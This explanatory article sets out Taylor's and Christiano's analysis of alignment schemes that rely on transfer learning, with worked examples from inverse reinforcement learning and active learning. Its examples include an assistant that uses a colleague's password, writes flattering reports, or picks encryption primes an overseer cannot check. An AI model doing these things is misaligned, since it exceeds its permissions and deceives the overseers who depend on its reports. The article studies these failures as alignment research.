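# When alignment schemes rely on transfer learning

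## What it means for an alignment scheme to rely on transfer

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended, and an alignment scheme is a proposal for solving it. Most schemes use machine learning, because nobody can write down what makes an answer good for every question a system might face. Instead, developers collect cases that people can judge, train a system on them, and use it on other cases.

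People could often judge the other cases too if they had to. But sometimes they can't, for example because a proper answer would take a person months or because nobody foresaw the case. The developers are then betting that what the system learned from the cases people could judge carries over to the rest. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, building on remarks by Paul Christiano, described such schemes as relying on transfer learning and tried to define when a scheme does this.

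### Learning from examples

In training, as Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes it, an optimisation algorithm searches a space of candidate models for one that scores well on a performance metric, using some training data. For noughts and crosses, the search can be as simple as playing every candidate against every other. Real training methods are much more sophisticated, but the score still depends only on what a candidate does with the training data.

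The training distribution is the range of inputs that developers draw training examples from, together with how often each kind occurs. Suppose they train a model to sort emails into complaints and praise, using a British retailer's correspondence from last year. The training distribution then includes many emails about late parcels and hardly any in Portuguese. The developers test the model on emails they held back from training. If it sorts 98% of them correctly, they can expect about 98% on next week's emails, provided that those are much like last year's. They can't tell from this result how well the model sorts Portuguese emails, because the test included hardly any.

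Statistical learning theory has an exact version of this. Let H be a finite set of candidate rules, and let the developers draw n examples independently from a distribution D. Write L(h) for a rule's error rate over D as a whole and L̂(h) for its error rate on the n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n )

With a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.03, so a rule that fails on 2% of the examples fails on at most about 5% of fresh inputs from D. A modern neural network can express far too many rules for this bound to be useful, but more sophisticated versions also assume that the examples come from D and guarantee performance only on D. None of these bounds applies to inputs from a different distribution, even in a looser form.

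The usual name for the mismatch is dataset shift, which *Projection and Projectability* defines as a difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Inputs that differ in kind from those in the training distribution are called "out of distribution". The Future Learning Collective argued in *Prospective Learning* (2022) that most research avoids the problem by assuming that the future resembles the past. Under that assumption, a learner that has seen pictures of objects with their names can do little more than name new pictures of the same objects.

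Some theory doesn't need the assumption. In online learning, the inputs can arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks, and for some sets of rules the learner's total error over T rounds exceeds that of the best rule in the set by no more than a constant times √T. But this limits only the total, so an error could still fall on the decision that matters most. The learner also has to see the correct answer after every round, which is impossible when nobody can judge the case.

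### Transfer with labels and without

Transfer learning in the ordinary sense is useful and uncontroversial. In *Transfer Learning and Intelligence*, Matthew Taylor, Kuhlmann and Stone (2008) proposed it as a way to learn large problems from much less training experience. In the version now familiar from language models, developers pretrain a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a modest number of labelled examples of the task they care about. They can hold back a few of those examples to test whether the fine-tuning worked, and collect more if it didn't.

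Taylor and Christiano meant something stronger, where the system gets no training on the new kind of input and there is no way to tell whether its answers there are right.

Take the expression n² + n + 41. For n = 0 its value is 41, for n = 1 it is 43, for n = 2 it is 47, and all of these are prime. Suppose that developers want a model to judge whether the value is prime, and that they can check the answer only when n is below 40. Consider two rules the model might learn:

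- Rule A: look for a divisor, and answer "prime" if there isn't one.
- Rule B: always answer "prime".

The expression is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so both rules are right in all forty cases. If the developers train on thirty of them and test on the other ten, each rule gets all ten test cases right. But at n = 40 the value is 1681, which is 41 × 41, so rule B is wrong.

If somebody can supply the right answer for n = 40, this is ordinary transfer, and that one label is enough to rule out rule B. If nobody can, more testing below 40 won't rule it out. Neither will a preference for simple rules, since rule B is the simpler of the two. The example is slightly unrepresentative, because anyone can check n = 40 by hand, while the schemes that worried Christiano and Taylor have no such easy check.

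### Christiano's doubt

Christiano's worry about transfer comes from *Learning and logic*, an essay on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. He had this worry before he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and before he moved to the Alignment Research Center, where he was working when Filan (2021) interviewed him.

The essay is about goals whose achievement nobody can observe. Christiano's toy case is a program f that is easy to write down but requires far too much computation to run. It takes two inputs and outputs 0 or 1, and the task is to find, for a given x, some y such that f(x, y) = 1. If f were easy to run, this would be a standard problem, because the learner could propose values of y and be rewarded whenever f output 1. Since running f is impractical, there is no reward to give. Christiano picked logic partly because it is about the simplest setting in which this problem arises.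 He also thought that, with enough work, one might be able to write a reasonable stand-in for human preferences as a logical expression, though a hopelessly complex one.

An obvious approach is supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. The developers sample logical sentences, have the learner estimate the probability that each is true, and score the estimates. Christiano mentions the log score, which is ln p for a learner that gave probability p to the correct verdict. A learner that gives 0.9 to the correct verdict scores −0.11, while one that gives 0.9 to the wrong verdict scores −2.30. But developers can compute this score only for sentences simple enough for them to evaluate, so the learner has to judge the hard sentences, which are the ones that matter, after training only on easy ones. Christiano called this "a strong form of transfer learning".

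He was "somewhat skeptical" that learning algorithms would generalise reliably to a domain "where it is impossible to even tell whether they are generalizing correctly". He found this kind of generalisation plausible for a simple function such as multiplication. But putting probabilities on logical sentences draws on a wide range of cognitive abilities, and any function that does it well will be complicated and messy. He would not have been surprised to find many models that do well on easy sentences and behave pathologically on very hard ones.

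Developers could instead train on their best guesses about the hard sentences, which would give them a system that estimates those guesses. Christiano thought this would not help with control.

This objection is fairly modest, since it is an intuition about learning algorithms with no experiment behind it. Christiano allowed that he might one day conclude that AI control has to rest on assumptions about transfer. He still hoped to solve the problem "without any leaps of faith", and he sketched an alternative in which a second learner looks for inconsistencies in the first one's probabilities. The hardest part of the objection to dismiss seems to be that we couldn't tell whether a model had generalised badly. Engineers deal with such models all the time, but they rely on being able to notice the problem.

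### Taylor's three situations

Taylor's post, "What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning?", quotes Christiano's doubt and turns it into a way to classify schemes. It first appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical alignment research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the site's launch on 18 March 2015 (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015) and listed the post as new there on 11 April 2016 (MIRI, 2016), so the post was published no later than that date. It is now on the successor site, the AI Alignment Forum, which officially launched on 29 October 2018 (*AI Alignment Forum*, Effective Altruism Forum).

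Taylor analyses a system by its components. These are learned parts, such as a predictor, that are too complex for anyone to specify by hand. For each component, she asks which of its behaviours affect the rest of the system and whether people can test those behaviours.

The definition concerns a learned component's effect on the rest of the system, rather than simply whether the component is good, because nobody can verify everything about a component, including its internals, and nobody needs to. A predictor's internals can cause harm only through outputs that the system uses. If people can test all of those outputs, it doesn't matter how strange the internals are.

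**The behaviour is checkable.** Taylor's example is a predictor of a human who thinks for a short time. The system gives it a question, gets back a probability distribution over the person's answers, and uses an answer sampled from it. People can test the distribution by asking the person. If two predictors differ significantly, enough questions will show which is better. This testing works because any question might be put to the person, even though not every question will be.

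Checkable behaviour is behaviour whose quality people can establish with acceptable effort on any input the system may meet. Taylor calls this "easy to test" and gives a more precise definition. Suppose there are ten candidate components, one of them good and the other nine with no guarantees. The behaviour is testable if people can use these ten to produce a component about as good as the good one, with some overhead. For the predictor, they can use active learning, which means finding questions on which the candidates disagree, asking the person those questions, and discarding the candidates that got them wrong. If every question splits the remaining candidates in half and the answers are free of noise, ten candidates take about four questions and a million take about twenty. But if each bad candidate is wrong about just one question, and that question is different for each candidate, no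 question removes more than one of them, and the effort may no longer be acceptable.

Her other checkable example is a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one is easy, since you just plug in the values and evaluate the formula. If the rest of the system depends only on whether a solution exists, this check is enough. But if it uses the particular solution, there may be many correct ones that pass the check, and some of them might make the rest of the system behave badly.

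Approval-directed agents, which take the actions an overseer would approve of, are a borderline case. Some of their important behaviour may be hard to test, because an overseer can fail to understand what an action involves, but Taylor thought a sufficiently smart and informed overseer could test all of it.

**The behaviour is uncheckable, but similar to something checkable.** Now the predictor gets a question and a time limit, and must predict how a person would answer after thinking for that long. Having somebody think for two weeks is too expensive, so the developers can test the predictor only on shorter periods of thought. But the rest of the system uses predictions of what the person would say after ten weeks.

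Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* gives a reason to want predictions of what someone would conclude after long deliberation, such as ten weeks of thinking. With a function J that returned the right answer to any question, he could build a machine that computes J("What should the machine do?") and then does it. To approximate such a function, he imagines taking a question, thinking about it for a few days with J available to consult, and writing down an answer. If his answers match J's, further reflection leaves his views unchanged, and J reflects his considered judgment. A designer with this kind of plan needs good predictions of long deliberation, but each real example takes someone days to produce.

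A scheme relies on transfer when it works only if a component behaves as well in cases the developers can't check as it does in similar cases they can. In Christiano's logic problem, for example, a component predicts the value of a number from its logical definition. The developers test it on numbers they can compute, and the system uses it for numbers they can't.

Taylor did not think this situation hopeless. Thinking for ten weeks is at least the same sort of activity as thinking for one, and researchers have since tried using quick human judgements to help predict slow ones. But similar behaviour can come from quite different internal processes. A shallow pattern-matcher might predict fairly well what somebody says after a minute. To predict the outcome of weeks of work, a system probably has to decide which lines of thought are worth following, which is something like planning of its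 own. In a separate discussion, Taylor worried about a predictor that is very good at planning but only mediocre at working out the human's goal. It could predict people's plans well throughout training and then occasionally output a plan optimised for the wrong objective. She offered this as one possible failure, not necessarily the most likely one.

**The behaviour is not even similar to anything checkable.** Taylor's example is an AI that is supposed to maximise the number of paperclips. The developers have it build a model of the world, search that model for the "paperclip" concept, and give the concept, which is the component here, to a maximiser. They can partly test the concept by using the model to predict what pictures of paperclips look like and comparing those with pictures of actual paperclips. But the system will use the concept to choose plans, including plans to manufacture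 paperclips with new technology, and these are extremely difficult to test even with a lot of resources. Predicting pictures correctly is poor evidence about such plans. A concept that covered both paperclips and convincing photographs of paperclips might pass the picture test, and a maximiser with that concept could end up printing photographs instead of making paperclips.

Taylor also counts value learning as relying on transfer. A model of human values predicts what people do, and people can test those predictions. But if a system is going to maximise the values in the model, they have to be right, and good predictions don't establish that. Someone who takes a second slice of cake may value cake, or may value being thin and have little willpower. Both explanations predict that the person eats the cake, but a system maximising the person's values would act very differently depending on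 which explanation its model used.

The classification therefore applies to uses of a component, not to the component itself. The same predictor of human behaviour is checkable when a system samples short answers from it, relies on transfer when the system uses it to predict ten weeks of human thought, and is in the paperclip position when someone extracts a set of values from it to maximise. Knowing that a predictor passed its tests isn't enough to tell which of these uses a scheme involves.

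Taylor shared Christiano's pessimism. She strongly preferred approaches that don't rely on transfer, but she saw "some chance that transfer learning will be necessary in practice" and thought it was not yet clear whether it would be. She said that perhaps we aren't totally doomed if a scheme has components like the paperclip concept, and that we should at least hope for some way to test them in principle, which would make them ordinary cases of relying on transfer. She asked that future work pay close attention to which important behaviours are easy to test, which are only similar to those, and which are neither.

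## Sorting the parts of a scheme by what can be checked

To use Taylor's three situations on a real proposal, you need to know which of them each part of the proposal is in. The people proposing the scheme may not tell you, but you can usually work it out as follows:

1. List the learned components. Leave out anything that people wrote by hand and can inspect, such as the code that passes messages between components.
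2. For each component, list every way its behaviour affects the rest of the system or the outside world.
3. For each item on this second list, name somebody who could check the behaviour and estimate what that would cost. Use the hardest input the system may meet, since typical inputs are often much cheaper to check.
4. If the cost is acceptable, the behaviour is checkable. If it isn't, look for a similar behaviour that somebody can check. If there is one, the scheme relies on transfer. If there isn't, the component is in the same position as the paperclip concept.

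### A chat assistant with a long job

Suppose a developer collects conversations, asks raters which of two replies is better, and trains a reward model on their answers. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to train an assistant. Later, a retailer gives the assistant access to its computers and asks it to move the firm's stock records to a new system, a job that takes a week and about 4,000 commands.

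This scheme has two learned components, the reward model and the assistant. The reward model affects the rest of the system only through the scores it gives during training. The assistant has at least four kinds of effect: it answers questions in chat, runs commands, handles things the retailer didn't mention, and reports on what it has done.

The chat answers are mostly checkable, since a rater can judge an ordinary one in a few minutes.

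The commands are harder to check. An engineer who spends two minutes on each would need 133 hours, more than three working weeks, which defeats the purpose of using the assistant. The engineer could instead check 40 commands at random in 80 minutes. This works well for common faults. If 10% of the commands are faulty, the sample will include at least one of them about 98.5% of the time. But if a single command deletes the backups, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it. So whether the commands are checkable depends on how much harm one of them can do.

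Now suppose the assistant finds a colleague's password in a file, and using it would get round a fault that has held up the work for a day. No rater ever judged the assistant in that position. Raters did judge its replies to users who asked whether they could borrow a colleague's password. Advising people to leave passwords alone is similar to leaving them alone, so the scheme relies on transfer here. (Whether chat training does carry over to agents is an empirical question, which a later section covers.)

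Checking the final report means comparing it with the log of commands, which takes about as much work as checking the commands themselves. In the chat training, raters mostly had no log to compare with, so an assistant that describes what happened and one that describes what the reader would like to hear could both have scored well. Christiano's intended and instrumental policies, discussed later, make this ambiguity precise. The report therefore relies on transfer too, which is awkward because the retailer would probably use it to decide whether anything else needs checking.

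So far the reward model has only scored chat replies. Suppose the developer now has the assistant generate thousands of week-long plans and carry out whichever one the reward model scores highest. The reward model is the same, but it now has to rank plans unlike anything raters have seen, and the search will favour any plan that the reward model badly overrates. This seems much closer to the paperclip case than to the original use.

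One informal way to judge whether two behaviours are similar, since there is no formal test, is to try to describe a component that does well on the checkable behaviour and badly on the other. If you can only think of contrived examples, the similarity is probably strong. An assistant that gives sound advice about passwords but ignores its own advice when a deadline is close doesn't seem contrived, because plenty of people are like this, so the similarity in the password case is fairly weak. If two reviewers disagree about where a behaviour belongs, it is safer to choose the worse situation, because a mistake then leads only to some unnecessary testing.

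The same steps give the following results for three designs that are common in alignment proposals:

| Design | Behaviour that matters | Who could check it | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | The actions it takes | An overseer who understands what each action involves | Checkable with such an overseer, otherwise relies on transfer |
| Reward model that scores outputs in training | Its scores for whatever the trained model produces | Raters, for outputs they can judge | Checkable for short, simple outputs; relies on transfer for long or technical ones |
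| System that maximises inferred human values | The plans that rank highest on those values | Nobody, although people can test its predictions of what humans do | Not similar to anything checkable |

Developers can rely on checks of the reward model only if they repeat them during training. Training changes the assistant in whatever way raises its score, so it eventually produces outputs quite unlike the ones raters saw at the start. The developer can send these new outputs to raters and retrain the reward model on their ratings. A developer who skips this is relying on the reward model to transfer from the old outputs to the new ones, even for short answers.

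### Overseers who see an action but can't judge it

An approval-directed agent can be hard to check even though the overseer sees every action, because the overseer may lack the knowledge to judge what it sees. Researchers call this the informed oversight problem.

Suppose an agent has to supply a large number n for encryption that outsiders can't factorise. It could multiply two large primes chosen at random. Or it could take one of the primes from a short list that an outsider also holds, who could then factorise n and read the messages. Either way, the overseer sees a number several hundred digits long. The overseer needs to know how the agent chose the primes, but has no practical way to work this out from n, even with another week to study it.

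An uninformed overseer is in one respect worse than a check that is impractical to run. When a check would take someone ten weeks of thought, developers who can't run it at least know that they don't have the answer. An uninformed overseer gives an answer anyway, and the training process treats it like any other. If the overseer approves every n that looks random, the agent also gets full reward for the compromised numbers.

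So step 3 requires asking what a human reviewing the actions would need to know and whether they could find it out, not just saying that a human will review them. Taylor is probably right that a sufficiently informed overseer would be enough, but this condition becomes harder to meet as the agent learns more than its overseer does.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Taylor's strongest claim was that good predictions of human behaviour don't show that a system has the right values to maximise. Researchers have since studied this problem mathematically, so we can say fairly exactly when she is right.

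The usual method for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the environment, and a learner looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. If this works, the learner can use that reward function in an environment where copying the expert's movements would be useless.

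The difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A constant reward explains anything, since every action is then as good as every other. Here is a less silly example. A woman stands in a lobby with two buttons. The left button opens the door to a café and the right one opens the door to a stairwell. Consider two reward functions:

| Reward function | Pressing left | Pressing right | Being in the café | Being in the stairwell |
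|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Button | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases she gets a total of 2 if she presses left and 0 if she presses right, so both reward functions predict that she presses left. Occasional mistakes wouldn't help us tell them apart. Most of this research assumes that the expert is noisily optimal, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total value of taking the action and carrying on from there, and λ sets the amount of noise. With λ = 1, she presses left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, under either reward function, so no number of observations would show which one is correct.

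Then an electrician swaps the wires, so the left button opens the stairwell. The best action is now to press right under the place reward, but still to press left under the button reward. If she wanted coffee, a robot that maximises the button reward on her behalf will take her to the stairwell every time.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom there is. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) for the probability of then reaching state s′, and γ for the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. You can choose any function v you like, giving each state a value, and the reward function

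f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

produces exactly the observed policy. In the lobby example, with no discounting, the formula gives pressing left a reward of 2 − v(café). Setting v(café) to 2 gives the place reward, and setting it to 0 gives the button reward. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers and the policy determines only n(k − 1) of them. For 20 states and 5 actions, this leaves 20 numbers out of 100 completely free, even if you know the expert's policy perfectly.

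This example is a small version of Taylor's argument. So far, the example assumes that the woman is good at getting what she wants, and the problem gets considerably worse if she might not be.

### Preferences and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Observers see only the policy, p(R), and have to work out both parts from it.

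Take the person from the previous section who eats a second slice of cake. All of these pairs predict what she does:

- She values cake and plans well.
- She values being thin and has little willpower.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever her reward function is.
- She gets one point for doing whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
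- She hates cake, and her planner reliably picks whatever she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because their argument already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every state. An observer who picks one of the compatible reward functions and maximises it could lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

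The natural reply is that some of these explanations are absurd, and that a preference for simple explanations should get rid of them. This is how people usually escape results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the thing in question, and argue as follows:

1. Any compatible pair yields the policy, since you just apply the planner to the reward. So the policy takes hardly any more code than the simplest pair.
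2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce the third or fourth explanation on the list. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
3. Given any sensible pair (p, R), you can put a minus sign in front of both parts. The resulting pair predicts the same behaviour with the opposite values, and is almost exactly as simple.
4. The pair that we would consider reasonable is probably a good deal more complex than the degenerate ones.

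They prove the second and third steps for programming languages in which the operations involved are short. The fourth is a conjecture, and their main evidence for it is the amount of detail a reasonable pair has to contain. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifts when they are first shown irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, and a reasonable planner would have to specify how large this effect is for wine and for chocolate. People also disagree about which decisions count as mistakes, so behaviour alone can't determine what the planner should look like.

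The weak point is the phrase "about as simple". A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for every extra bit of code, so an explanation that needs just 20 more bits gets about a millionth of the weight. If the shortest description of human behaviour included our actual values and biases, the true pair might get much more weight than the degenerate ones. But differences of this size also depend on the programming language, and nobody has a principled way of choosing one, so a 20-bit advantage would be a poor reason to trust an AI system with the future.

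People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so the result doesn't show that inferring values is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what counts as a preference and what as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. The learner has to get these from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

Looking inside the person might help show what they want. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has four tens. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confident manner that he has the tens. These two motives have exactly opposite reward functions in this hand. If you could read the algorithm she used, you could see whether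 she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But you would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, which is itself a hard problem.

A system with the right reward function could still cause trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person pursues her goals imperfectly, a system that maximises her reward does better by taking over her decisions, unless something in the reward function counts against this. For example, someone who values being thin might not want a machine to make it physically impossible for her to eat cake.

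### Ways of narrowing down the reward

Several groups have found conditions under which inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward that works in new environments. They all address the kind of ambiguity in the lobby example, and they make assumptions about the expert to do so.

One approach is to restrict the reward functions the learner may consider. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend only on the state, which rules out the button reward. They proved that a state-only reward that explains an optimal expert will work under any dynamics, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment's states are suitably connected.

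They tested this on simulated tasks. In one, an agent learned a reward in a maze where the way round a wall was on the left, then had to reach the same goal when the way round was on the right. Only their method with state-only rewards consistently reached it. In another, they learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward turned the ant round and crawled with the back legs. It scored 130.3, against 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a copy of the original running policy.

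These are good results, but the experts were programs that the researchers had trained on the true reward, so it was safe to assume that they behaved near-optimally. The state-only restriction is also doubtful for people. The woman in the lobby may care about the button itself, for example because it's the only one she can reach from a wheelchair. People also care whether they earned their money or stole it. You could include the history of past actions in the state, but then "she pressed the left button" becomes a fact about the state and the restriction no longer rules out much.

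Another approach is to watch the expert in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough, or if the expert discounts the future differently in each. The lobby example shows why. Let b be how much more the woman likes pressing left than pressing right, and c how much more she likes the café than the stairwell. Her behaviour before the rewiring implies that b + c = 2. If she presses right 88% of the time afterwards, then b − c = −2, so b = 0 and c = 2, which means she prefers the café and has no preference between the buttons.

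This requires that her reward is the same in both environments, that she is noisily optimal with a known amount of noise, and that the observer knows her exact probabilities. The last requirement matters a lot. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a pass-or-fail test, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether two environments are different enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that environments can pass this test and still provide almost no information about her reward.

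Their counterexample has two states, one good and one bad, and two actions. In the first environment, the actions don't affect which state comes next. In the second, one action increases the expert's chance of remaining in the bad state by a small probability β. With β = 0.01 and their discount factor of 0.9, an expert in the bad state avoids that action about 50.2% of the time. If the expert's reward were the exact opposite, the figure would be about 49.8%. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of observations, so with realistic data the learner could easily infer the true reward multiplied by −1. The mistake becomes obvious in a third environment, where an action decides whether the agent stays in the good state. Working through the example shows that an agent with the true reward stays about 66% of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward about 36%.

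Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments respond to actions. If the learned reward explains both experts to within an error ε̂, then the loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound about four times worse. The constants can also be terrible: under the usual model of noise, the bound grows exponentially with how far ahead the expert looks. They also show that a reward learned in one environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones, which is reassuring if the new environment is similar and no help if it isn't.

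In the most recent work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses where to watch the expert, picking the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. On a set of 100 small mazes, one version of the method needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often picked mazes that were impossible to solve, which are useful because an expert who can't reach any goal and wanders at random reveals that it has no preference among the other squares.

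They also prove a result that matters more for Taylor's argument, which is that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as the learner sees more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any environment where demonstrations are available, so more demonstrations can't reduce it. An AI system that plans with technology nobody has yet built is likely to face a lot of this second kind of loss. All their experiments used small environments that a computer can solve exactly, with experts designed to be noisily optimal.

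None of these results resolves the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because all of them assume the planner is known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, do allow for suboptimal experts, with an extra error that depends on how far from optimal the expert is. This is fine for an expert who is slightly clumsier than the model assumes, but people with systematic biases can be far from optimal.

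More environments can still provide useful evidence about biases. Suppose that, the evening before, the woman with the cake gets the chance to have somebody lock the cupboard, and she takes it. This suggests that she values being thin, but only if we assume that her decisions the evening before reflect her values better than her decisions in front of the cake. Most of us would assume that, but it is a normative assumption that somebody has to supply.

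### Asking people what they value

An obvious alternative is to ask people what is good or bad. Someone who eats cake may also tell you they wish they hadn't. It isn't clear that Taylor's argument applies equally to models that learn from such statements.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied learning of this kind. They collected people's judgements of actions described in text, covering ten aspects of values including honesty and fairness. In their basic set-up, an agent repeatedly chose from 10 actions drawn at random from a set of 50, and received a noisy score based on the human judgement of its choice. The agent couldn't change its representation of the actions, a table of how similar each pair was, and could only learn how good the actions were. The researchers then tested agents on actions the agents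 had not encountered during this phase.

Agents whose similarity tables were closer to people's learned faster, took fewer bad actions while learning, and did better on the new actions. In a simplified mathematical model, errors also grow as the agent's similarities diverge from the human ones, and getting the similarities between old and new actions right matters more than getting those among the old actions right. In the same way, what a person learns about stealing bicycles from being told off for stealing sweets depends on whether they think the two are similar.

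For actions like these, Taylor's claim does seem too strong. A prediction that people would call some action dishonest is easy to check by asking them. Judging an unfamiliar action is similar to judging a familiar one. So a model of stated values can be checked on ordinary actions, and at worst relies on transfer for unfamiliar ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies in principle, since talking is a kind of behaviour and people could be systematically wrong or dishonest about their values. But we can get round it by assuming that people mostly mean what they say and have some idea what they want, which is much more plausible than assuming that they choose noisily optimal actions. The first assumption still isn't completely safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people change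 their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

Questions nobody has had to think about are the larger problem. Someone who says she wants to be healthy might care about having a body that works, or about keeping the particular organs she has. Present-day medicine gives her little reason to distinguish these, but a system that could replace her organs with better artificial ones would need to know which she meant. It could look for cases like this, where different readings of her words lead to different actions, and ask her about them. This is active learning again, and it works as long as she can understand the question and has a reasonably stable answer.

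A system that maximises its model of her values won't limit itself to such questions. It will search for the plans that score highest, and if it is much more capable than she is, she couldn't evaluate many of them even with a full description. We can't use her stated judgements to check those plans, for the same reason that the overseer couldn't check n.

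## Removing the need for transfer

Developers can sometimes redesign a scheme that relies on transfer so that people can check behaviour they couldn't check before. The system can ask for help whenever its training doesn't settle the answer. People can build a hard judgement from easier ones. Developers can penalise a model for contradicting itself, which doesn't require them to know the right answer. People can also learn what the training data shows and apply it to the new cases themselves. Each of these methods has drawbacks, and they tend to leave some reliance on transfer in a less obvious place.

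### Asking when uncertain

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell an old story in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well that researchers become suspicious and find that all the Soviet photographs were taken on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. The network had only learned to measure brightness. The story may be a legend, but Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues of a similar case in his laboratory, where a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

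Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that notices it has never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asks about one. They call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. One apparent approach is active learning, where the system asks questions on which its candidate rules disagree. This can go wrong if all the candidates are versions of the same bad idea. In an example from Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a system that has settled on brightness as the way to recognize tanks shows its user random patterns of pixels at various light levels to find the exact boundary. The user doesn't know what the system is testing and answers that none of these is a tank, so the system concludes that tanks appear only in very sunny pictures. In *Reliable prediction*, Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) also warned that active learners tend to ask "weird" questions. One remedy is to let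 the system ask only questions that might realistically come up.

"Knows what it knows" learning, or KWIK, goes further and takes the choice of questions away from the system. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define it as a kind of game:

1. The environment picks an input, and it may pick the nastiest one available.
2. The system either answers or says "I don't know".
3. If it answers, it must be within ε of the truth. A single worse answer loses the game, and the probability of losing must be at most δ.
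4. If it says "I don't know", it gets to see the right answer, perhaps with some noise. There must be a limit on how often this happens.

The simplest method that wins this game works on Taylor's ten candidates. Suppose one of the ten is always right and there is no noise. When all the remaining candidates agree, the system gives their answer, which must be correct because the good candidate is among them. When they disagree, it asks for the correct answer and discards every candidate that was wrong. At least one candidate must be wrong whenever they disagree, so each question removes at least one, and never the good one. After at most nine questions, only the good candidate is left.

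This argument holds even when new inputs don't resemble old ones, so it removes the reliance on transfer. A system choosing between the two rules about whether n² + n + 41 is prime would request the answer at n = 40, where the rules first disagree, instead of guessing.

The number of questions depends on the number of candidates, not the number of inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights whenever he is present, unless another patron is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With 20 patrons there are more than a million possible groups, but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so 379 questions are always enough.

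Other problems are much harder. People's answers are noisy, and if someone says "yes" to a borderline question 60% of the time, one answer is weak evidence. By the formula in the paper, estimating that percentage to within five points with 99% confidence takes up to 1,060 answers to that one question. Forbidding mistakes can also greatly increase the number of questions. Suppose the right rule is that an email is urgent if it has every feature in some subset of 40 possible features. A learner that is allowed to guess can find the rule with at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to ask something like a million questions. Efficient methods exist only for simple sets of candidates, such as small finite lists or linear rules with few variables, and not for neural networks.

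**No candidate is right.** In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Taylor pointed out that the right rule may not be on the list, because a system is too small to hold a full model of the universe. Suppose that ten tank classifiers, all trained on the same photographs, all measure brightness. Shown an American tank in sunshine, they agree that it is Soviet. The system asks a human only when the classifiers disagree, so it never asks about a mistake they all share. If the ten made different mistakes, the questions would eventually eliminate all of them, and the developers would at least learn that something was wrong.

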